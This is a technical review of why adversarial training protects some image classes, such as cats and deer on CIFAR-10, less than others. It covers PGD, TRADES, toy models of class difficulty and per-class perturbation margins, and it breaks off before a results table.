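# Setting adversarial training by class: perturbation size, regularisation and weight averaging

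## What is adversarial training, and how unevenly does it protect classes?

Adversarial training helps a machine-learning model resist inputs that someone has deliberately tampered with. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Each label is called a class. A normally trained classifier can be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still mislabel nearly all of them after a change too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training reduces this weakness by producing such altered pictures during training and teaching the network to label them correctly.

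Adversarial training makes some classes much more resistant to attack and others only slightly more, even when the training set has the same number of pictures of each. Since about 2021, researchers have tried to correct this by giving each class its own training settings, for example a larger or smaller allowed change to the pictures, or a heavier weight in the loss.

### Adversarial examples and PGD training

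An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes the model give a wrong label. A digital image stores a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, each between 0 and 255. "Small" usually means that no value changes by more than a fixed cap, called the perturbation margin, ε (epsilon). With a cap of 8, an attacker may change all the values at once, each by at most 8. Most code rescales colour values to lie between 0 and 1, so papers write this cap as 8/255, or about 0.031.

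A margin of 8/255 is customary on CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten equally large classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, used this margin to attack a normally trained network. The network mislabelled only about 6% of untouched test pictures, but under attack it mislabelled 100% of them in every class.

The usual statement of the defence comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote it as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

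$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \Big]$$

In this formula, x is a picture and y is its correct label. 𝒟 is the distribution that pictures and labels come from, and 𝔼 is the average over it. δ is the perturbation, ‖δ‖∞ is the size of its largest entry, and θ is the network's parameters. L is the loss, normally cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. It is large when the model is wrong or unsure. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any change within the margin can cause on one picture. The outer minimum is taken over the parameters, to make the average of these losses as low as possible.

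For a deep network the inner maximum is too hard to compute exactly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it in small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\big( x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}( \nabla_{x^t} L(\theta, x^{t}, y) ) \big)$$

The picture after t steps is xᵗ. The gradient ∇ gives, for each colour value, the direction of change that raises the loss. The sign function keeps that direction and drops the size, and α is the length of the step. Π is the projection: it takes any value that has strayed more than ε from the original picture and sets it back to the limit. (The attack climbs the loss. The word "descent" survives because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.)

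PGD training repeatedly takes a batch of pictures, runs the attack on each one against the current network, and updates the parameters on the attacked pictures alone. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and seven steps of size 2, starting from a random point within the margin. Their larger network reached 87.3% accuracy on untouched pictures and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. With normal training, the same architecture reached 95.2% on untouched pictures, so PGD training lowered that accuracy by about eight points.

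### TRADES

PGD training offers no direct way to choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from the observation that errors under attack are of two sorts. The model gets some pictures wrong before anyone touches them. Others it gets right, but they lie so close to the boundary between two classes that a change within ε tips them over. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each:

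$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big( f_\theta(x)\,\|\, f_\theta(x') \big) \Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. In the second, x′ is the perturbed picture, f_θ(x) is the list of probabilities the network gives the classes, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one such list is from another and is zero when they match. The correct label y does not appear in the second term, so if the network mistakes a clean picture of a cat for a dog, this term is lowest when it also classifies the perturbed picture as a dog.

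The regularisation strength β (beta), written as 1/λ in the original paper, is the weight on stable predictions relative to accuracy on clean pictures. Zhang and colleagues raised β from 1 to 5 on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a small and widely used network. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 44.7% to 50.6%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 87.0% to 81.7%. Averaged over all classes, the gain and the loss were nearly equal.

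### What the reported figures measure

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Average robust accuracy covers the whole test set, while R_k is the robust accuracy on class k alone. Worst-class robust accuracy, min_k R_k, is the lowest R_k of any class. A class is called hard if its accuracy after ordinary adversarial training is low, and easy if it is high.

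A picture counts as robust only if no change within ε can fool the model. Nobody can try every change, so in practice robust accuracy is measured with an attack, and a weak attack overstates it. PGD can stall when a network is so confident that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, which leaves the attack no direction to follow. A badly chosen step size also weakens it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to address these problems. It combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size, another gradient-based attack, and one that needs only the model's outputs. When Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models, robust accuracy for 13 of them fell more than 10 points below what the original papers had reported. PGD and AutoAttack figures therefore should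 not be compared directly, and the first measurements of class differences mostly used PGD.

Robust accuracy depends about as much on when in training it is measured as on the attack. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked PGD training on CIFAR-10 over 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. Robust accuracy on test pictures peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100. It fell to 48.6% by the end, although the loss on attacked training pictures kept falling throughout. This late decline is called robust overfitting.

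Because of robust overfitting, papers usually report two saved versions of a model: the best checkpoint, which scored highest during training, and the last checkpoint, saved at the end. The best checkpoint is normally chosen by its average score across classes, so it may not be the best for the weakest class. The choice of checkpoint can affect results more than the choice of method. Rice and colleagues found that plain PGD training, stopped early, matched the published result of TRADES (43.2% robust error against 43.4%).

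Weight averaging is another way to get a steadier model from a training run. Alongside the parameters θ, the program keeps a second set, θ̄, and after each update it replaces θ̄ with τθ̄ + (1 − τ)θ, where τ is slightly below 1. Older parameters count for exponentially less in this average, so it is called an exponential moving average (EMA). Training continues with θ, and the tests use θ̄.

### The gap between classes

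Xu and colleagues trained a PreAct-ResNet-18, a variant of the network above, once normally and once with PGD training at 8/255, and tested it with a 20-step PGD attack. The table shows the error for each of the ten classes; accuracy is 100 minus the error.

| No. | Class | Clean error, normal training (%) | Clean error, PGD training (%) | Error under attack, PGD training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
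| 0 | airplane | 4.0 | 11.7 | 44.9 |
| 1 | car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 34.3 |
| 2 | bird | 6.4 | 23.3 | 68.4 |
| 3 | cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 82.7 |
| 4 | deer | 6.1 | 20.8 | 74.7 |
| 5 | dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 66.4 |
| 6 | frog | 5.1 | 12.6 | 51.5 |
| 7 | horse | 5.2 | 9.8 | 47.0 |
| 8 | ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 40.8 |
| 9 | truck | 4.3 | 9.5 | 42.3 |

PGD training reduces accuracy on clean pictures more for cats than for cars, and it protects cats less against attack. On clean pictures, the error rate rises from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats, but only from 1.8% to 6.1% for cars. Under attack, the normally trained network misclassifies every picture, while the PGD-trained network correctly classifies about 66% of cars but only 17% of cats.

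Clean error roughly tripled for both cats and cars, so the wider gap between them may reflect an existing difference scaled up rather than special harm to cats. That can't explain the gap under attack, because all ten classes started at 100% error. Error under normal training also doesn't fully predict which classes end up most vulnerable. Deer started at 6.1%, close to frogs at 5.1%, but became the second most vulnerable class, with a lower error than dogs in the first column and a higher one in the last.

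Bird, cat, deer and dog have the highest errors under attack, between 66% and 83%, while the next highest, frog, is at 51.5%. These four are the usual hard classes of CIFAR-10. Papers often refer to them only by number, counting from zero, so bird is 2, cat 3, deer 4 and dog 5. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) single out classes 2, 3 and 4 in *CFA*, a paper on class-specific training settings. Some authors count from one, which makes cat class 4 and dog class 6.

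The ranking of classes by robust accuracy hardly depends on the attack. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, tested CIFAR-10 models from four training methods against five attacks. In all twenty combinations, cat had the lowest robust accuracy and car the highest. The accuracies themselves differ between papers, so a worst-class figure from one is a poor baseline for another. Under a PGD attack, their PGD-trained model correctly classified 25.3% of cat images, compared with 17.3% for Xu and colleagues' PGD-trained model.

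In measurements by Tian and colleagues, switching from PGD training to TRADES raised average robust accuracy under PGD attack from 52.1% to 56.3%, but it also widened the gap between the best and worst classes from 46 to 51 points. Cars gained nine points and cats four, while birds lost a little over one.

### How far the pattern extends

Tian and colleagues compared robust accuracy between classes on six image datasets. On MNIST, whose handwritten digits are easy enough that average robust accuracy exceeds 95%, the largest gap between two classes was still 6 points. The largest gaps reached 40 to 50 points on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in a hundred classes), STL-10 and SVHN (house numbers). On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the gap reached 80 points, but this figure is rough because it comes from a random sample of twelve classes and a faster training procedure.

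A larger network helps somewhat. With a WRN-28, which is wider and deeper, Xu and colleagues measured errors under attack of 77.2% for cats and 29.3% for cars. They also found the disparity in models trained against perturbations capped by total length (the ℓ2 norm) instead of by the change to each value, and in randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise and comes with a mathematical guarantee.

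Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made the broadest check on architecture and optimisation in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*. For each network, they recorded how far every class lay above or below the average, and compared these profiles by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same pattern. Across architectures, the similarity was above 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.83 on CIFAR-100, but it fell to 0.64 on MNIST, where they compared two small networks. The similarity stayed above 0.97 whether they replaced the standard optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, with Adam, used a cyclic learning rate, or weakened the weight decay (a penalty on large parameters).

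Those comparisons used normally trained networks, so they are only indirect evidence about adversarial training. The direct evidence is limited to five adversarially trained architectures on ImageNet, all with ℓ2 perturbations, whose profiles agreed to above 0.92.

Benz and colleagues found a gap between classes even under normal training, whereas Xu and colleagues call the differences there negligible. In the Benz study, a normally trained ResNet-56 classified 83.7% of cats correctly against an average of 92.9%, and adversarial training widened the worst class's shortfall from about 9 points to about 30. The table above fits the Benz finding better, with clean errors of 11.3% for cats and 1.8% for cars before any adversarial training.

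Newer models still have a gap between classes. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) examined 17 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, and found that cat was the weakest class in 76% of them. They used a certified score, which averages proven lower bounds on the ℓ2 change needed to alter a prediction, so their numbers are not comparable with accuracy under PGD. Models with higher overall scores tended to have larger gaps between classes. This may be partly because the gap is the difference between two scores, which can be larger when scores are high.

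### Why the average conceals it, and what "fairness" means here

With ten equally large classes, each class's accuracy counts for a tenth of the average. If the robust accuracy on cats of the network in the table fell from 17% to zero, its average robust accuracy would drop by less than two points, which a reader could easily mistake for noise. With a thousand equally large classes, losing all accuracy on one would lower the average by at most a tenth of a point.

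The standard illustration is a traffic-sign recogniser. Xu and colleagues imagine one that performs well overall but is inaccurate and easy to fool on a few signs, and Wei and colleagues give the stop sign as an example. Averaging over all signs assumes that attacks fall evenly on them, but an attacker can target the sign that the recogniser protects worst. Mistakes also differ in severity, since missing a stop sign is more dangerous than missing a parking sign.

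Xu and colleagues named this the problem of "robust fairness". They consider a model fair if its clean error and its error under attack are each about the same for every class. A model that is equally bad on every class would meet both conditions, so they also aim for a low overall robust error, and their training objective penalises only classes that do worse than the average by more than a set tolerance. Later papers mostly reduce this to a single number, the worst-class robust accuracy.

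"Fairness" in this literature therefore means parity between labels, whereas elsewhere in machine learning it usually concerns groups of people. Xu and colleagues mention that a face-identification system might protect some ethnic communities less than others, but their experiments are on animals, vehicles and house numbers. A classifier can treat labels equally without treating groups of people equally. For example, a street-scene classifier might be as robust on "pedestrian" as on "car" but easier to fool about pedestrians in wheelchairs than about those on foot. The figure for the class would not show this difference because it averages over all pedestrians.

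## Why does one training setting affect classes differently?

PGD training gives every class of CIFAR-10 the same margin, the same attack and the same weight in the loss, yet the trained network correctly classifies about four times as many attacked images of cars as of cats. Deep networks are too complicated to trace exactly how this happens, so researchers have looked for the cause in toy problems. These have only two classes, whose examples follow a simple probability distribution, and a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the results, and picks a class by whether the total exceeds a threshold. Researchers can then work out exactly which classifier is best on clean inputs and which is best under attack, and compare their accuracy on each class.

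Three models differ in what makes one class harder than the others. In the model of Xu and colleagues, the hard class has more spread-out examples. Wei and colleagues assume that the feature an attacker cannot change is less reliable for the hard class. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DAFA*, attribute the difficulty to the class's closeness to other classes.

### A hard class that is more spread out

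Xu and colleagues draw two equally common classes from normal distributions. The class means are η and −η on every feature, and the hard class has K times the standard deviation of the easy one, with K > 1. The features are equally informative, so the best linear classifier gives them equal weight, with or without an attack, and only its threshold remains to be chosen.

An attack with margin ε moves every feature by ε towards the other class, so the most robust classifier is the ordinary best classifier for two classes centred at η − ε and −(η − ε). Xu and colleagues prove that, for any ε between 0 and η, the boundary moves towards the hard class, which raises that class's clean error and lowers the easy class's.

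The reason is easiest to see with one feature. Let the hard class have centre 2 and standard deviation 2, and the easy class centre −2 and standard deviation 1. The classifier assigns every input above a threshold t to the hard class. The total error is lowest where the two curves are equally high:

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{t-2}{2}\right)=\varphi(t+2)$$

Here φ is the standard bell curve, and the solution is t ≈ −0.34, where both curves have a height of about 0.10. If an attacker moves every example by 0.5 towards the other class, the shift is half a standard deviation for the easy class but only a quarter for the hard class. At −0.34, the easy curve doubles in height to 0.20, while the hard curve rises only to 0.13. Raising the threshold now saves more easy examples than it loses hard ones, and the best threshold becomes −0.08.

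| Training ε | Boundary | Clean error, hard (%) | Clean error, easy (%) | Average clean error (%) | Error under attack of 0.5, hard (%) | Error under attack of 0.5, easy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.34 | 12.1 | 4.8 | 8.5 | 17.9 | 12.3 |
| 0.5 | −0.08 | 14.9 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 21.5 | 7.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.24 | 18.9 | 1.3 | 10.1 | 26.4 | 4.1 |

Training at 0.5 widens the gap in clean error from about 7 points to 12, while the average clean error barely changes. Xu and colleagues had asked whether the wider gap in adversarially trained networks is only a by-product of their lower average accuracy, and in this model it isn't. They also simulated data with two features, and the boundary moved in the same direction for both logistic regression and a small neural network.

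However, the model differs from real networks in two ways. Adversarial training makes its hard class easier to attack, raising the error from 17.9% to 21.5%, whereas on CIFAR-10 it gave even cats some protection. It also improves the easy class's clean accuracy, which on CIFAR-10 fell even for cars. The model can adjust only a threshold, so any gain for one class is a loss for the other. A real network also changes which features it relies on, which can help or hurt every class at once. The model therefore explains the uneven split between classes, but not the loss of clean accuracy that they all share.

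Evidence is mixed on whether the classes that are hardest in normal training also do worst after adversarial training. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, Xu and colleagues found that the digits 8 and 3 had the highest clean errors under normal training (6.1% and 5.8%) and the highest errors under attack after PGD training (73.7% and 63.4%). But the digits 0 and 6 both had a clean error of 3.6% under normal training, and their errors under attack after PGD training were 47.2% and 62.6%. Deer and frogs diverged in a similar way on CIFAR-10.

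### A hard class with a less reliable robust feature

In Wei and colleagues' model, the classifier can change which features it relies on. Each input has one robust feature, equal to +1 or −1, which the attacker cannot flip. It also has d weak features, normally distributed with mean η for one class and −η for the other, where η is small. A classifier can predict the class well by combining many weak features, though each is a poor predictor alone, and an attacker can shift them all. The robust feature matches the label with probability p_y, which is above one half for both classes but lower for the hard class than for the easy one.

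The classifier has a single adjustable number, w, which is the weight on the robust feature relative to each weak one. The clean accuracy of class y is

$$A_y(w)=p_y\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d\eta+w}{\sqrt d}\right)+(1-p_y)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d\eta-w}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The first term covers inputs whose robust feature is right. The second covers those whose robust feature is wrong, so that the weak features have to outweigh it. Wei and colleagues test with a margin of 2η, just enough to reverse the average of every weak feature, and the formula for robust accuracy is the same with −η in place of η.

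If p̄ is the average of the two reliabilities, training with margin ε leads to

$$\hat w_\varepsilon=\frac{1}{2(\eta-\varepsilon)}\ln\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}$$

A larger margin therefore puts more weight on the robust feature. For one class alone, clean accuracy is highest when w is ln(p_y/(1 − p_y))/2η, which is lower for the hard class. Since p̄ lies between the two reliabilities, normal training already sets w above the hard class's optimum and below the easy class's. Adversarial training then moves w further from the hard class's optimum, but at first closer to the easy class's.

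Wei and colleagues illustrate the model with η = 0.4 and reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.7. With these values and ten weak features, the formulas give the following accuracies.

| Training ε | w | Clean, easy (%) | Clean, hard (%) | Under attack, easy (%) | Under attack, hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 93.3 | 90.7 | 19.2 | 16.5 |
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 93.1 | 87.5 | 33.1 | 27.5 |
| 0.35 | 12.4 | 85.1 | 70.1 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

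Between the first row and the last, the hard class loses 21 points of clean accuracy and gains 53 points of robust accuracy, while the easy class loses only 8 and gains 65. When w is very large, the classifier uses only the robust feature, so each class's accuracy equals that feature's reliability, which is 85% for the easy class and 70% for the hard class. This looks much more like cars and cats than the moving threshold does, because both classes lose clean accuracy and gain robustness, and the hard class loses more and gains less.

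In Theorem 4, Wei and colleagues prove the pattern in general. Once w is above the easy class's optimum, increasing it further lowers clean accuracy more for the hard class than for the easy one. For every positive w, an increase also raises robust accuracy less for the hard class than for the easy one.

### How far the theorem reaches

Wei and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that strong attacks during training harm hard classes. That follows for clean accuracy, but under the theorem, the hard class's robust accuracy improves at every step, only more slowly than the easy class's. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, however, the robust accuracy of the hard classes fell around the best checkpoint once the training margin exceeded 8/255. The two findings lead to different advice. If robust accuracy only rises more slowly, a larger margin still makes the hard class safer, and the objection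 to it is the loss of clean accuracy.

The ranges of training margins don't match either. The formula for w holds for training margins below η, and the test attack has a margin of 2η, so the training margin is always less than half the test margin. The fall on CIFAR-10 appeared when the training margin was larger than the test margin. Extending the algebra beyond η shows that the best classifier ignores the weak features entirely and robust accuracy stays at p_y. In this model, more adversarial training never makes a class easier to attack.

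Wei and colleagues go on to use the model to argue for a separate margin for each class. A more basic difficulty with this argument is that the model has one w for both classes and no adjustable threshold that could favour either. Training the two classes with different margins would still produce a single w, and raising it always adds more robustness to the easy class than to the hard one. No combination of margins could therefore move robustness from the easy class to the hard one. Moving the threshold does this in the model of Xu and colleagues, but that model has no choice of features.

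### A hard class with close neighbours

Lee and colleagues keep the unequal spread within classes and also vary the distance between the classes' centres. Their hard class has its centre at η on every feature and standard deviation σ, which is above 1. The easy class has its centre at −αη and standard deviation 1, so increasing α moves the classes further apart. They prove that as this distance grows, the hard class's error and the gap in error between the classes both fall. Both results hold for normal training on clean inputs and for adversarial training under attack.

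The errors depend on half the distance between the class centres, and an attack reduces that half-distance by ε. Adversarial training therefore faces the same problem as normal training on classes that are closer together. Lee and colleagues also show that, for inputs with many features, the gap grows increasingly fast as the distance shrinks, so the same ε widens the gap by more points when the classes are close together.

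In the one-feature example above, with the centres 4 apart, the gap grows from 7.3 points for the normal classifier on clean inputs to 13.6 points for the robust classifier under an attack of 0.5. With the centres 6 apart, it grows only from 1.6 to 3.6 points. The gap roughly doubles in both cases.

In this model, distance changes the size of the gap in error between the two classes but doesn't create it. If both classes have the same spread, they have the same error at any distance, since each is equally far from the other. Distance alone can make one class harder only when there are at least three. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with three identical bell curves in a row, where the middle class is the hardest because its examples can be misclassified on both sides.

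Their experiments on CIFAR-10 are better evidence than the theorems. They used TRADES to train one network on cats and four other animals (horses, deer, dogs and birds), and another on cats and four kinds of vehicle (planes, ships, trucks and cars). They tested both with A³, an automated attack. Cat had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first network and the highest in the second. The cat pictures were the same both times, so a fixed property of those pictures, such as their variety, can't by itself make cat a hard class. Consistent with this, the full ten-class network mistakes attacked cats for similar classes, such as dogs, far more often than for dissimilar ones.

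In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues paired birds with deer, horses or trucks, in order of increasing distance from birds. As the distance grew, birds became easier to classify and the accuracy gap between the two classes shrank, under both normal training and TRADES. Deer, horses and trucks had nearly the same accuracy when paired with each other. This makes it less likely that trucks were an easier class to pair with for some reason other than distance, though three pairs is a small sample.

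Lee and colleagues then compared variance and distance across all ten classes, using features from the second-to-last layer of a network trained with TRADES. They defined a class's distance as the average distance from the centre of its features to the centres of the other nine classes, and its variance as the average squared distance of its own pictures' features from that centre. Robust accuracy correlated clearly with distance but showed no apparent correlation with variance. They conclude that distance matters more than variance for how hard a class is in adversarial training.

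That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. It rests on ten points, and both measurements come from the network whose accuracy they are supposed to explain. Training pushes the classes apart in the second-to-last layer, so a class that the network never learned to separate will be close to its neighbours there, whatever the original cause. That layer may also compress a class whose pictures vary a great deal, whereas the theory of Xu and colleagues concerns the spread of the inputs. The missing correlation is therefore weak evidence against their theory. The experiment with cats among animals and vehicles doesn't have this problem, because Lee and colleagues chose the neighbours themselves.

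Closeness between classes could also explain some of the exceptions that ordinary difficulty doesn't. In CIFAR-10, deer are close to other four-legged animals, while frogs are not. If so, a class is hard only relative to the other labels in the dataset, and adding or removing a label could change which class is weakest. Lee and colleagues based their training method on this idea, and it reduces performance more on classes close to a hard class than on distant ones.

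### Classes of unequal size

Unlike CIFAR-10, most image collections outside the laboratory have more pictures of some classes than of others. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) analyses the effect of adversarial training on top of that imbalance. It models two classes as bell curves with the same shape but different centres, with the majority class R times as common as the minority. It studies only clean accuracy, and defines accuracy disparity as the majority's accuracy minus the minority's.

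They find two separate effects. The robust classifier changes the relative weights of the features, which generally lowers clean accuracy for both classes even when the classes are equally common. It also moves the threshold in favour of the majority class, because an attack brings the classes closer together. Each input then gives weaker evidence about its class, so the classifier does better by relying more on which class is common.

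One of their examples has four robust features, with centres at ±1, and 48 weak ones, with centres at ±0.5. All have a standard deviation of 1, ε is 0.75, and the majority is about 7.4 times as common (R = e²). Normal training uses all 52 features and gets fewer than one example in a thousand wrong in either class. Robust training drops the weak features, because an attack of 0.75 can reverse them. The minority's clean error is then

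$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln R}{2(\eta-\varepsilon)\sqrt m}-\eta\sqrt m\right)$$

with m = 4 robust features and η = 1, which comes to exactly 50%. The majority's error stays below 0.1%. If the classes were equally common, ln R would be zero and both would have an error of 2.3%. Dropping the weak features therefore accounts for about two points of the minority's error, and the imbalance for nearly all the rest. The margin appears in the denominator, so the penalty for being rare grows quickly as ε approaches η.

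Hu and colleagues also show that finding the best robust classifier in this setting is equivalent to linear regression with a penalty on large weights, where the penalty's strength is proportional to ε. A larger ε shrinks the weights more, so the decision depends more on class frequency.

The result depends on the assumption that the data follow a bell curve. Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values much more often. With a large enough imbalance, the standard and robust classifiers both assign every input to the majority class, so adversarial training adds nothing to the disparity. When the class centres are far enough apart relative to the imbalance, adversarial training reduces the disparity.

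Hu and colleagues found both kinds of behaviour in their experiments. With imbalances of 2, 5 and 10, adversarial training increased the disparity on simulated bell curves and on MNIST, and the increase grew with the imbalance. With a small two-layer network on CIFAR-10 cats and dogs, the increase fell almost to zero at imbalances of 5 and 10, because normal training already misclassified nearly all of the minority class. They suggest that CIFAR-10 has heavier tails than MNIST, and they found that its images were more scattered.

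Hu and colleagues' bell-curve model has no disparity when its two classes are equally common, because they have the same shape. It therefore can't explain the gap on balanced CIFAR-10. It describes a second source of disparity, class imbalance, which would add to the effect of any difference in difficulty. A dataset whose hard class is also rare would combine the two, and Hu and colleagues leave a theory of that combination to future work.

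### More than two classes, and a margin for each

All these theorems concern two classes. They are hard to extend because, with more classes, the boundaries divide the space into many-sided regions, and the share of a bell curve inside such a region has no simple formula. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) instead gives an upper bound on the worst-class robust error for any number of classes. One part of the bound depends on the network and the training set. The other is the spectral norm of the robust confusion matrix, a table of how often the network mistakes attacked examples of each class for each other class. The spectral norm is the most a matrix can stretch a vector, and it tends to be large when the mistakes concentrate on a few classes.

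This fits the experiments with cats, where it matters which classes the network confuses as well as how often it errs. But the confusion matrix comes from an already trained network. The bound therefore gives a quantity worth reducing, but does not explain why the network confuses cats and dogs in particular.

Large margins may cause an outright loss of robustness because they lead a model to discard cross-class features, which several classes share, as cars and trucks share wheels. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) proves that a large ε makes a model more likely to discard such features, because doing so lowers its loss on attacked training examples. Its experiments link forgetting these features to robust overfitting. If classes with close neighbours depend most on shared features, a large margin could harm them more than it helps. That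 last step is an inference, and the proof concerns features rather than hard and easy classes.

Two recent models give each class its own training margin. In *Taming the Long Tail*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) combine robust and weak features with an adjustable threshold, which the model of Wei and colleagues lacks. (This is not the group that introduced TRADES.) They conclude that suitable margins, larger for the rare class and smaller for the common one, can offset an imbalance in the training data. Lee and colleagues prove that, of two classes, the one trained with the larger margin gains clean accuracy while the other loses it.

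In both models, the classes have the same spread and equally reliable robust features. They differ only in frequency in the first model and only in margin in the second. Neither model includes a class that is inherently hard to classify, like cat in a balanced dataset, so the models don't show whether such a class needs a larger or smaller margin.

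## Should hard classes be trained with larger or smaller perturbations?

Two well-known methods for protecting weak classes change the size of the training perturbations in opposite directions. Xu and colleagues use larger perturbations for a class that is too easy to attack, since a network trained against larger perturbations should be more robust to the usual size of 8/255. Wei and colleagues use smaller ones for weak classes, because in their experiments large training perturbations made the bird, cat and deer classes less robust. Both groups reported a gain for the worst class on CIFAR-10 with a PreAct-ResNet-18.

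### How unequal margins move the boundary

The one-feature example from the previous section illustrates the argument for giving hard classes a larger margin. The hard class has centre 2 and standard deviation 2, and the easy class has centre −2 and standard deviation 1. Suppose the training attack moves hard examples by 0.8 towards the other class and easy examples by only 0.2. The centres of the attacked classes are then 1.2 and −1.8. They are 3 apart, as they would be with a margin of 0.5 for both classes, but both are 0.3 further to the left. The best threshold also moves 0.3 to the left, from −0.08 to −0.38, which puts it further from the centre of the hard class.

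| Training margin, hard | Training margin, easy | Boundary | Clean error, hard (%) | Clean error, easy (%) | Error under attack of 0.5, hard (%) | Error under attack of 0.5, easy (%) | Average under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.08 | 14.9 | 2.8 | 21.5 | 7.8 | 14.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.38 | 11.7 | 5.3 | 17.3 | 13.2 | 15.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 18.7 | 1.3 | 26.1 | 4.3 | 15.2 |
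| 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.14 | 14.2 | 3.2 | 20.6 | 8.8 | 14.7 |

Compared with training both classes at 0.5, margins of 0.8 for the hard class and 0.2 for the easy one lower the hard class's error under attack by about four points and raise the easy class's by about five. The average has to get slightly worse, because training both classes at 0.5 already gives the lowest average error against an attack of 0.5. Swapping the two margins instead raises the hard class's error by nearly five points. The classes become equally vulnerable at a threshold of −0.5, which takes margins of about 0.92 and 0.08. Each class then has an error of 15.9%, so the hard class's error is 5.6 points lower than with equal margins and the average error is 1.2 points higher.

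Raising the hard class's margin to 0.8 while the easy class stays at 0.5 gains the hard class only about one point. The larger margin pushes the boundary away from the hard class, but it also brings the attacked classes closer together. That moves the boundary back towards the class with more spread and undoes more than half of the shift. In this model, a hard class benefits from having a larger margin than the other class, and much less from the size of the margin itself.

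The theorem of Lee and colleagues on unequal margins gives the size of this effect for two classes with equal spread. Their classes have centres at η and −η on each of d features, with a standard deviation of 1, and the training margin of the class at η is larger by Δ. The best boundary lies halfway between the attacked centres, which puts it Δ/2 closer to the class with the smaller margin. The clean errors are then

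$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt d\,\Big(\eta+\frac{\Delta}{2}\Big)\right)\quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\left(-\sqrt d\,\Big(\eta-\frac{\Delta}{2}\Big)\right)$$

for the class with the larger and the smaller margin respectively. With equal margins, both would be Φ(−√d η). The theorem's wording has this the wrong way round, with the larger margin increasing a class's clean error, but its inequalities and its proof both support the version given here. The same comparison holds when both classes face a common test attack ε, with η − ε in place of η.

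### Enlarging the margin of a weak class

Xu and colleagues separate a class's clean error from its boundary error, the share of pictures that the network gets wrong only under attack. Their method, Fair Robust Learning, can respond to a high boundary error in two ways. It can weight that error more heavily in the loss, or it can enlarge the class's training margin, which they call remargin. The printed rule for the margin of class i is

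$$\varepsilon_i \leftarrow \varepsilon_i\cdot\exp\big(\alpha\,(B_i-\tau)\big)$$

where B_i is the class's boundary error on a validation set, τ is a tolerance of 5 or 7 percentage points, and α controls the speed of the change. No margin may exceed 16/255, because very large perturbations reduce clean accuracy.

The printed rule probably lacks a term. In the PGD-trained network described earlier, even cars have a boundary error of 28%, far above a tolerance of 5%. As printed, the formula would enlarge every class's margin at every update until all reached the cap. The fairness constraint in the same paper compares the tolerance with how far a class's boundary error exceeds the average, and the rule for loss weights also subtracts the average. The intended exponent is presumably α(B_i − B̄ − τ), where B̄ is the average boundary error. That formula would shrink the margin of any class whose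 excess is within the tolerance, although Xu and colleagues describe only increases.

With the average subtracted, remargin ranks classes differently from robust accuracy. In the PGD-trained network, boundary error averages 39%. It is 54% for deer, 48% for cats and 45% for birds, the only classes more than 5 points above the average. Cats have the lowest robust accuracy, but the network misclassifies a third of them even without an attack, so deer would get the largest increase. Dogs, another of the four usual hard classes, have a boundary error of about 39% and would get no increase.

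Training starts from a network already trained with PGD and continues at a low learning rate. The error rates come from 300 validation images per class. The next table gives results under a PGD attack at 8/255, with a tolerance of 5 points. Each cell shows average and then worst-class robust accuracy, converted from errors.

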